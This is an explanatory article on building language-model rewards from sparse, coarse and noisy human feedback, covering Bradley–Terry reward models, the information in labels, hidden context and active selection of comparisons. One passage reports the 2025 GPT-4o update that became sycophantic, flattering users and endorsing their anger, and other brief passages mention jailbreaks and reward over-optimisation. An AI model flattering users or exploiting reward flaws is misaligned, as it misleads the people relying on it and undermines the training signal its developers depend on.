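# Building Rewards for Language Models from Sparse and Coarse Human Feedback

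## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it where people can recognise good output but nobody can write down a formula for it. The standard example is a helpful answer to a question. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token from a probability distribution that it computes from all the text so far. RLHF shifts those probabilities so that the answers people like become more likely.

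Reinforcement learning gives every attempt a model makes a numerical reward and makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, but people can judge only a few of those attempts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the solution that most later work follows. The researchers trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a separate neural network to predict the contractors' choices and used it to score everything the robots and game-playing programs did. The human feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

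### The steps of training

Five years later, OpenAI applied the same idea to general-purpose language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the resulting model, InstructGPT, whose training method became the template for the field.

The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. A model pretrained on web text continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a large pretrained model that, when prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", names George W. Bush and then continues with scraps of unrelated web pages. To correct this, about 40 OpenAI contractors wrote example answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The developers then train one copy of the fine-tuned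 model further. This copy is the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. They freeze another copy as the reference model and use it to measure how far the policy has moved from it.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, so they had to process each ranking as one unit.

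The developers then fit the reward model, a network that predicts the reward of responses no person has judged, and finally use it to train the policy. InstructGPT's policy was trained on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy wrote a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and an update raised or lowered the probability of that response. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new judgements of the current policy's responses and fitting a new reward model to them.

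The recipe worked well for its time. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the untuned GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Current recipes have more stages and far more data. Lambert gives the example of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, which was trained on about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then with a short run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or an answer key for a mathematics problem. Because the check takes little compute and is usually right, such tasks also suit research on weak rewards. An experimenter can withhold, delay or corrupt the label and measure how much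 worse the policy performs.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number instead of scores for possible next tokens. The contractors supply choices rather than numbers, so the developers need a rule that connects those choices to the reward model's output.

The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 proposal for analysing paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it in two lines. Suppose each item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge picks A over B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Write each strength as p = e^r, so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

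P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle.

Training adjusts the reward model until the observed choices look as probable as possible. For a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss function is

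loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

If the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred response one point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Preference pairs therefore leave the zero point of the scale undefined. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. Similarly, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the "chosen" response is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

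### Optimising the policy

The reward model is a proxy reward: it stands in for the judgement people would have made, and it can come apart from that judgement. It is least trustworthy on text unlike anything the contractors saw. Developers therefore let the policy chase reward only at a price. They maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and E is the average over prompts and over the responses the policy writes. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single response it comes to β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). A response that the policy and the reference model find equally probable costs nothing, and one that the policy has come to favour costs more the more it favours it. The constant β sets the price.

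Length affects the penalty because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token in a 1,000-token answer becomes 1% more probable than it was under the reference model, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times more probable, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 10. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about one point of reward, which equals the lead that wins a comparison 73% of the time.

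What remains is to turn a score into a change in the network. Nobody can differentiate through the act of picking a token, so the standard method, the policy gradient, takes another route. The average reward is a sum over all possible responses of probability times reward, and a line of calculus turns the gradient of that sum into an average over sampled responses:

gradient = E[ (R − b) · Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)) ].

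Here R is the reward for the whole response, with the KL penalty already subtracted. The sum runs over the tokens, and each term is the direction to move the network's parameters to make that token more probable. The number b is a baseline, often the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. Subtracting it makes individual updates less variable without changing the average update. The baseline also determines the effect of a low reward. If a good mark counts as 1 and a bad mark as 0, then without a baseline a bad mark multiplies the gradient by zero and produces no update. With a baseline of 0.5, a bad mark makes the response less probable.

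R stands outside the sum, so the same number multiplies the gradient of every token, whatever that token contributed. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that InstructGPT used, partly addresses this with an extra network that estimates a separate value for each token. It also limits the size of each update. The simpler algorithms that Lambert describes omit the extra network and give every token in a response the same credit.

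### The forms feedback takes

Most published recipes use preference pairs, but people can express judgements in other ways, and each has to be converted into a reward differently. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) formally defines several of these and gives a loss for each. Its experiments use simulated robots and driving tasks, but the definitions also apply to text.

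| Form | What the person gives | How it usually reaches the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb | A good-or-bad mark on one response | The model predicts the chance of a good mark |
| Preference pair | The better of two responses | Bradley–Terry loss |
| Ranking | An order over several responses | Split into pairs, then Bradley–Terry loss |
| Score | A number, say from 1 to 10 | Squared error between predicted and given score |
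| Edit | An improved version of the response | The edit and the original form a pair, with the edit preferred |
| Written critique | Comments in plain language | No standard route |

Critiques give more detail than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings but take more effort. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts this trade-off between richness and efficiency among the method's fundamental limits. Scores can express more than comparisons because they show how much better one response is, but people calibrate them poorly. Annotators differ in what they mean by a 7, and the order in which they see the examples changes the scores they give. Critiques can carry the most information per judgement, but turning loose, ambiguous prose into a number is a hard learning problem.

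Binary labels, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, are easy to collect because each takes one click, often from a user who was already reading the answer. But each label covers only one response, so a lenient user and a strict one can give opposite labels to the same answer. In a preference pair, the same person judges both responses, so their strictness cancels out. The usual way to handle the lack of a comparison is to train the reward model as a classifier, with the loss −log σ(r) for a thumbs-up and −log(1 − σ(r)) for a thumbs-down. Some newer loss functions train the policy directly on binary labels, without a reward model.

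### Four ways a label can fall short

People often use "sparse" and "noisy" interchangeably for at least four separate problems with human feedback, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged. A single example shows them all.

An assistant's typical answer is 1,000 tokens long, and users rate one answer in a hundred with a thumbs up or thumbs down. After 10,000 answers, the assistant has written ten million tokens and received 100 ratings.

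At a rate of one in a hundred, labels are scarce, and actual rates may be even lower. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers used the thumb buttons on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The study attributes this to motivation, since people at work have little reason to stop and click. The paid labelling that reward models usually depend on is limited by money instead, especially when the judge must be a doctor or a lawyer. In both cases, the standard solution is to train a reward model on the few labels and use it to judge the remaining output.

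A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a 1,000-token response is a delayed label because it judges the whole response without showing which parts were good or bad. This is true even if the click comes a second after the answer ends. Suppose the answer explains a tax rule correctly for 600 tokens, gets one figure wrong, and carries on correctly to the end. A thumbs-down lowers the probability of all 1,000 tokens, including the correct explanation. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens earned the reward. Christiano and colleagues had an easier version of this problem because their contractors compared clips of a second or two instead of whole games. Feedback is sparse if its labels are scarce, delayed or both.

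A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a coarse label because it has only two values. An answer that is nearly perfect and one that is barely acceptable may both get a thumbs-up. However careful the person is, the label can carry at most one bit of information. Sometimes the pipeline also discards detail that the person provided. Lambert notes that early work at Anthropic asked people to mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to "A" or "B" to train the reward model.

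Feedback can have some of these three faults without the others. Paying contractors to give every answer a thumbs up or down makes labels plentiful, but they are still delayed and coarse. Asking for a page of comments on one answer in a thousand produces detailed labels, but very few of them. A program's unit tests can judge every attempt, but a pass or fail doesn't show which line broke.

The fourth fault is that labels can be wrong. Some errors are random, as when a user's finger slips or a tired contractor stops reading. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for mistakes on close calls, but under it they all but vanish when one response is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought this too optimistic, so they assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. The better clip's chance of winning then never exceeds 95%, however large its lead.

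Agreement between judges gives a rough idea of how noisy their judgements are. InstructGPT's contractors, who had passed a screening test, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement is not error, since two careful people can want different things from an answer, but it still limits what a reward model can be expected to learn from such data. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose judgements they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%.

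Other errors lean in one direction and are called systematic bias. Lambert lists several that recur in preference data, where judges favour longer answers, certain kinds of formatting, a good opening, and agreement with what they already believe. Nam and colleagues describe a similar problem with their signal, which they infer from the tone of developers' follow-up messages. A developer may be annoyed by a correct answer that is hard to follow, or pleased with a plausible one that contains a subtle mistake. In the running example, the user who does not know the tax rule gives the wrong figure a thumbs-up.

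Random slips and systematic bias need different treatment. Suppose accurate answers deserve a thumbs-up 70% of the time and flattering ones 50%. If one thumb in ten flips at random, the observed rates are 66% and 50%. The gap is smaller, but accurate answers still lead, and enough ratings will make that clear. Now suppose there are no slips, but flattery wins over some users who should have objected, which raises the rate for flattering answers to 80%. They now lead, and collecting more ratings only makes the wrong conclusion more certain. Sparse feedback can also add bias. The one user in a hundred who clicks is probably not typical of the other 99, and a reward model fitted to the clickers' taste will apply it to everyone.

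On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it started to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much of the shift came from the ratings. A trial with a small group of users before the launch had looked good, but OpenAI also used thumbs ratings to judge such trials, so the same bias towards agreeable answers could have affected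 both the training and the test.

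## How much information a label carries

Information theory measures in bits how much a model can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a ranking or a written answer. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely outcomes carry more. A one-in-four outcome carries 2 bits, and a one-in-a-hundred outcome carries about 6.6.

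A good-or-bad label has two outcomes, and on average it can carry no more than its entropy,

H(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p)),

where p is the chance of a "bad". If half the responses are bad, the entropy is 1 bit, the highest it can be. If 10% are bad it falls to 0.47 bit, and if 1% are bad, to 0.08. In that last case a "bad" still carries 6.6 bits when it comes, but the 99 "good" labels around it carry about 0.014 bit each, because everyone expected them. Feedback therefore thins out as a model gets better, which is one reason to choose with care which responses raters see.

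The assistant in the earlier example collected 100 ratings for ten million tokens of output. If 90 of those ratings are thumbs-up, the whole batch carries at most 47 bits, or about six bytes.

A ranking of several responses can carry more information than a single comparison. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a ranking of four can carry up to log₂(24) = 4.6 bits. Splitting it into six preference pairs gives less than 6 bits in total because some of the pairs are redundant. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits. This redundancy helps to explain why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled the pairs together. Even if the contractors had ranked nine responses to each of the model's 33,000 training prompts without a mistake, their rankings would have carried at most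 about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes.

### What noise takes away

Real labels carry less than their entropy because some of them are wrong. Nobody can count the wrong ones directly, but the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors allows an estimate. Suppose each of them picks the truly better response with probability a. Two contractors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.726,

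which gives a = 0.84. If either response was equally likely to be the better one, a label that is right 84% of the time carries 1 − H(0.16) = 0.36 bit. It takes about three such labels to supply one full bit.

The calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer, that the two raters err independently, and that both have the same reliability on every pair. If both contractors prefer longer answers for the same bad reason, they will agree on some wrong answers, and 0.36 bit is too high. If some pairs are harder than others, 0.36 is too low for a learner that can tell which are which. For example, contractors who were always right on 45% of pairs and guessed on the rest would also agree 72.6% of the time, but their labels would carry 0.45 bit on average to that learner.

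Some pairs seem much harder to judge than others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public preference data and averaged their scores. On about a quarter of the training pairs, the average score was higher for the response that the human had rejected. The researchers then ranked a separate set of pairs by how strongly the models favoured the human's choice, and had GPT-4 label the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 96% of pairs at the top of the ranking, 54% in the middle and 16% at the bottom. GPT-4 can be wrong too, but this spread is hard to explain if the human raters were equally reliable on every pair.

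Other datasets give similar figures. The 63% in the table below comes from the same paper. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, used students as annotators and measured agreement separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The last two columns use the formula and the assumptions above.

| Who judged what | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one rater | Bits per balanced label |
|---|---|---|---|
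| Anthropic's crowd workers against its researchers | 63% | 75% | 0.20 |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | 70% | 82% | 0.31 |
| InstructGPT, screened contractors | 72.6% | 84% | 0.36 |
| InstructGPT, a second group with no screening | 77.3% | 87% | 0.44 |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | 86% | 92% | 0.61 |

The unscreened contractors agreed with one another more often than the screened ones, so agreement is at best a loose guide to quality. Agreement also depends on the task. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, human agreement averaged 67% but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task.

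Raw agreement includes agreement by chance. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, reports 67.4% agreement between raters but a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chance agreement matters most when comparing thumbs-up/thumbs-down labels with preference pairs. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction-tuned open models, the same annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable and 72% of the time on which of two answers was better. Chance may explain part of this gap. If 80% of the answers were acceptable, two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs.

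### Do few bits mean little learning?

A well-known argument holds that training on such labels must be extremely inefficient. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) makes it with numbers, for tasks with verifiable rewards:

1. A pass-or-fail label on a whole response carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only if the model succeeds half the time.
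2. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, supplies a right answer at every token. That is worth roughly 3 bits per token for most of the training run.
3. In reinforcement learning the model must write the whole response before the label arrives. A response of 10,000 tokens then yields less than 0.0001 bit per token, and one of a million tokens less than a millionth of a bit.
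4. A model cannot learn more from a signal than the signal carries.

The conclusion is that each unit of computing power buys up to a million times less learning in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

When a question has many possible answers, the right answer carries much more information than a verdict on a guess. Suppose a question has 100 equally plausible answers. A model that sees the right one learns 6.6 bits. A model that guesses and then learns only whether it guessed correctly gains 0.08 bit on average, because 99 times out of 100 the verdict rules out just one answer. The advantage disappears when there are only two possible answers, since learning that a guess is wrong then reveals the right one.

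The essay's figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less than the limit in pretraining too. Graded scores could raise the one-bit limit, though the essay expresses doubt that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. Bits also differ in value, since much of what a model learns in pretraining is the exact wording of text that nobody needs. The essay reconciles its argument with the evident success of reinforcement learning by guessing that models get very good at the tasks they train on and gain little elsewhere.

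The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how many bits an improvement needs. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found cases where very few are enough. They froze an open model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 numbers, which control how much of several fixed random changes to add to its weights. At 16 bits each, these numbers total 208 bits. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, reinforcement learning with this update reached 91% accuracy, while supervised training on worked solutions reached 83%.

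The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76% and one of its tables gives 88.2%. The gain is clearer on harder tests, where the average score across six sets of mathematics problems rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion parameters were trained. An update of 208 bits therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement from full training. In the GSM8K run the policy wrote about 90,000 answers, so its reward signal carried at most 90,000 bits, and the update could hold only a tiny fraction of that.

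Morris and colleagues hypothesize that the result comes from how reinforcement learning separates signal from noise. If the policy writes k answers to a problem, the useful information is at most k · H(R) bits, where R is the pass-or-fail reward. Most of the variation between answers, such as phrasing or the order of steps, is unrelated to R. In their account, these variations push the parameters in random directions and cancel over many samples, while features that correlate with correct answers push in the same direction each time. A worked solution doesn't separate the useful parts from the rest, so the model has to imitate all of it, and a small update doesn't have the capacity for that.

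*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reaches much the same view from another observation. Supervised training on a model's own successful answers provides a signal at every token, yet it works less well than reinforcement learning on a single reward per answer. The essay accepts that the reward carries few bits, but concludes that they count for more because they concern the goal itself. It adds that reinforcement learning can only finish what pretraining has nearly achieved. A footnote excludes rewards that measure the wrong thing, but this is the normal case with human labels. If raters like a confident tone, the signal favoring confidence accumulates over samples as steadily as the signal favoring correctness.

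There is good evidence for the dependence on pretraining. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares versions of the same model that differ in how often they produce the desired output before reinforcement learning begins. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the version with a head start, meaning it already produced the output more often, reached 100% under both a sparse reward and a denser one, while the other two finished at 0% under both. However, an older 7-billion-parameter model with no head start did learn to produce the output after a delay. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any training algorithm that uses only outcome rewards needs exponentially many of them to improve much on the base model.

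For a developer with few labels, the bit count is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model will improve. A few bits can be enough if the model already gives the desired answer some of the time and the label rewards the right behavior. If the model almost never succeeds, H(p) is close to zero and each label carries little information.

### What a comparison leaves out

Preference pairs seem to contain less information than rewards, because the rewards of two responses determine which is better, but knowing which is better isn't enough to work out their rewards. In many settings the loss is small. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can run on comparisons instead of rewards, as long as it tolerates small errors in the reward.

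Their procedure keeps a set of all reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new attempt, the procedure checks whether the functions in the set give it roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without asking anyone. If they don't, it has people compare the new attempt with a fixed reference attempt many times, and converts the share of wins into a reward gap by applying a rule such as Bradley–Terry in reverse. The algorithm needs no more attempts than it would with true rewards, and the number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how long training runs.

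The proof requires that the rule linking reward gaps to win rates is known and that the win rate keeps rising with the gap. If the rule is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify even with two candidates. A judge who always picked the better response would violate the second condition, because the win rate would be 100% for small and large gaps alike. The developer can infer the strength of a preference only because the judge is inconsistent. Under Bradley–Terry, the win rate rises very slowly at large gaps, so widening the range of possible rewards from 3 points to 10 multiplies the theorem's limit on the number of comparisons by about a million.

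The proof also assumes that all the comparisons reflect one underlying reward, which is false when raters want different things. Suppose that, on a scale of 1 to 10, six in ten raters would give answer A a 6 and answer B a 5, and the other four would give A a 2 and B a 9. A wins 60% of the comparisons, but its average score is 4.4 and B's is 6.6. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons puts A's reward 0.41 above B's, and hiring more raters only makes that estimate more precise.

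If the minority instead scores A at 5 and B at 6, the comparisons stay the same, but A now has the higher average, 5.6 against 5.4. A method that uses only comparisons can't distinguish this case from the previous one, so whichever answer it favours will have the lower average in one of them. A written comment from the minority could show which case applies.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result that even unlimited comparisons cannot always recover the ordering by average value. They trace this to hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model. Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Although these users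 have only a mild preference, they outvote the minority who badly need the information, so training steers the assistant away from mentioning the grants.

They also show that the usual loss instead ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here means a response's average chance of beating the alternatives. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every response, so carelessness alone does no lasting harm to it. The average is not always the better target, because it gives great weight to a small group with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves call potentially dangerous, and it requires scores that are comparable between people.

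Hidden context also arises when developers merge datasets. In Anthropic's public preference data, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the reward model's input doesn't include the rater's instruction. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time. One trained on both sets of labels did so 25.1% of the time, because harmful answers often look helpful.

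Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response. Its estimate of the share of variation explained by the response was 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate sets but 0.53 for the merged data, so the model detected the conflict without being told about the two instructions. Scoring each response by the low end of its range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method can flag responses that people disagree about, but it cannot recover how much each side cares.

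### Raters with limited attention

Comparisons can also mislead when all raters want the same thing. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which a rater always values type A responses at 1. Type B responses are worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise values them at 0. The rater therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, although the rater's own valuations of B average 4.

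Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, generalizes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the reward gap Δ. Xing replaces Δ with η + β·Δ, where β measures how much attention the rater gives the comparison and η is a habit, such as picking the first or the longer answer. A split close to 50–50 can then mean that the responses are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way few raters notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. The usual loss treats both cases as a small reward gap.

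Entropy doesn't distinguish informative labels from uninformative ones. A label that comes out 50–50 because nobody looked at the responses has an entropy of 1 bit but carries no information about quality. When β, the rater's attention, is small, the information in a label is roughly proportional to β². Suppose two responses are one point apart and habit doesn't affect the label. At full attention (β = 1), the better response wins 73% of the time, and the label carries 0.16 bit about which is better. At β = 0.1, it wins 52.5% of the time, and the label carries 0.0018 bit, about ninety times less. A few careful judgements can therefore be more informative than many hasty ones.

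Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority prefers the better response in every pair. Suppose A is truly better than B, and B better than C. Raters look closely only when comparing B with C, so B beats C 88% of the time, while A beats each of the others just 60% of the time. B's average win rate is (40 + 88) / 2 = 64% and A's is 60%, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not fix this.

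It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Xing looked for signs of it in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. If a single score per model explained all the votes, the log-odds of each model beating the next would sum to zero around any loop of models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, the sums deviated from zero by more than chance allows (p = 0.008), but using the best single score per model lost only about 0.003 bit per vote. Differences in taste could produce this mismatch as well as inattention, since the votes pool many users and prompts.

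Xing's other dataset shows more directly how little a choice reveals about the size of a difference. In a perception experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. Each choice carried 0.33 bit about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bit about the size of the gap. Response times carried 0.035 bit about the size of the gap. People took 2.2 seconds on average for a tie and 1.4 seconds for the widest gap. Rating platforms usually record response times already, and Xing suggests releasing them with the labels. Judging two written answers is much slower than judging two bars, so it is unclear whether response times would reveal as much there.

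## Spreading a few labels over many responses

A reward model lets developers use each human judgement many times. Suppose a policy trains on 31,000 prompts, as InstructGPT's did, and makes ten passes through them with eight responses to each prompt. That requires about 2.5 million scores. At a minute each, people would need about 41,000 hours to supply them, or about twenty years of full-time work for one person. A reward model trained on a few tens of thousands of judgements supplies them all automatically.

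The reward model computes these extra scores from its training labels and what the network learned in pretraining, without any new human judgement. If no contractor compared a blunt refusal with a polite one, the model extrapolates the blunt refusal's score from other comparisons. These extrapolations are often good, because a pretrained network already represents qualities such as politeness and correctness, and a few labels can be enough for the reward model to learn which of these matter to people. But when an extrapolation is wrong, the error recurs on every similar response. If it makes the scores too high, the policy can learn to produce more of those responses, which is how over-optimisation begins.

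How much a label reveals about other responses depends partly on which responses people compare. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) models responses as points in a graph, linking two if the pretrained network treats them as similar or if somebody has compared them. Estimating how two unjudged responses compare then means following a path of links between them, and each link adds uncertainty. The analysis suggests that comparing responses that share an opening and then branch, like a tree, helps when tasks are varied and labels are few.

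Qiu and colleagues tested this on chat, dialogue summaries and school mathematics, with about 20,000 pairs per task. Policies trained on the branching pairs beat policies trained on the same number of ordinary pairs 65% of the time on average, ranging from 58% on summaries to 74% on chat. GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the comparisons, so some of the gain may come from matching GPT-4's preferences more closely.

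### Choosing which pair to show

A developer who has a budget for 20,000 labels can also choose which pairs to label. When the reward model predicts a 50% chance that raters will prefer one response, it can mean that raters are split, in which case one more label adds little information, or that the model hasn't seen enough labels to predict their choice. The obvious rule of labeling pairs with uncertain outcomes doesn't distinguish between these cases.

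A single reward model can't separate these cases, but an ensemble, a set of models fitted on the same labels from different random starting points, often can. If a hundred models all predict 50%, they all treat the pair as a toss-up, and a rater's answer gives no information about which models are right. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but by the entropy formula a rater's answer gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bit of information about which half is right.

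A team at Google DeepMind built a whole training system around this idea. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts on subjects from creative writing to coding. Each prompt yielded one choice between two responses, and the choices arrived in batches of 64. The team compared four algorithms:

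| Algorithm | Who writes the responses | Which pair the rater sees | When the models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random responses | Once, after all choices are in |
| Periodic | The most recently retrained policy | Two random responses | Retrained from scratch every 400 batches (25,600 choices) |
| Online | The current policy | Two random responses out of 16 | After every batch |
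| Information-directed | The current policy | The pair, out of 16 responses, that causes most disagreement in the ensemble | After every batch |

A hundred reward models of this size would take far too much computation, so the ensemble in the fourth algorithm consists of 100 small heads on one shared network. The heads add well under 5% to the shared network's parameters. Each head combines a small random network that stays fixed with a second one that is trained. On responses like those already judged, the second network has learned to compensate for the first, so the heads give similar predictions, but on unfamiliar responses the random networks still affect the output and the predictions differ. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the rater will choose the first response, and the rater sees the pair for which these predictions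 vary most.

One prompt in Asghari and colleagues asks whether a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce and melons is positive or negative in sentiment. The heads disagreed least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a choice could only show a preference in wording. They disagreed most on "positive" and "Neutral.", where a choice bears on which answer is right. The heads were still in their initial state, so their disagreement reflected only how differently the network represented the two texts, which is a sensible place to start when no labels exist yet.

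### Keeping online training from collapsing

The policy in this system learns from predicted choices. For a response y and a rival y′ to the same prompt, the update multiplies the gradient of log π(y|x) by

signal = P(y beats y′) − 1/2 + ε,

where the reward model supplies the probability and ε is a small positive constant, which the team calls an affirmative nudge. Every pair goes in twice, once in each order. If y has an 80% chance of winning, then without ε the two signals are +0.3 and −0.3 and add up to zero. With ε at, say, 0.01 they become +0.31 and −0.29, so that on balance the policy becomes slightly more likely to write the kind of thing it has just written.

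Without the constant ε, the online algorithm improved for a while and then its win rate collapsed, as in earlier online systems. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate to postpone it, gave lower win rates than adding ε. Asghari and colleagues report the effect but don't explain it. One possibility is that lowering the probability of a poor response raises the probability of other text, some of which is worse. A small net push towards the policy's own responses would counteract this. The system also measures the KL penalty from a running average of the policy's own recent parameters instead of a frozen reference model, so the policy can move far from its starting point if it changes slowly.

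These updates rely heavily on the reward model. For every choice a rater makes, the online algorithm samples 32 responses, 16 to the prompt the rater saw and 16 to another prompt, and scores them all. It then makes eight updates to the policy. Only two of them concern the pair the rater judged, and even those use the reward model's prediction in place of the actual choice. The team's best attempt at training the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model, beat offline training but fell well short of the online algorithm.

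### A tenfold gain, and a projected thousandfold one

Asghari and colleagues measured each policy by its win rate against the starting model on 1,000 held-out prompts. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. It reached that win rate before the periodic algorithm would have retrained for the first time.

The thousandfold gain in the paper's abstract is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve of the form 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b) to each algorithm's win rate, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants. When both curves are extended, information-directed exploration with a million choices matches offline training with a billion. The experiments stopped at 200,000 choices, so the comparison extends the first curve to five times that number and the second to 5,000 times.

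The projection is also sensitive to the fitted exponents. A gain of 10 at 20,000 choices and 1,000 at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for the old. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230. The gain counts how many offline labels would be needed to catch up, so a nearly flat offline curve is enough to make it very large. The result will be hard for outsiders to check because the paper deliberately omits details needed to reproduce it.

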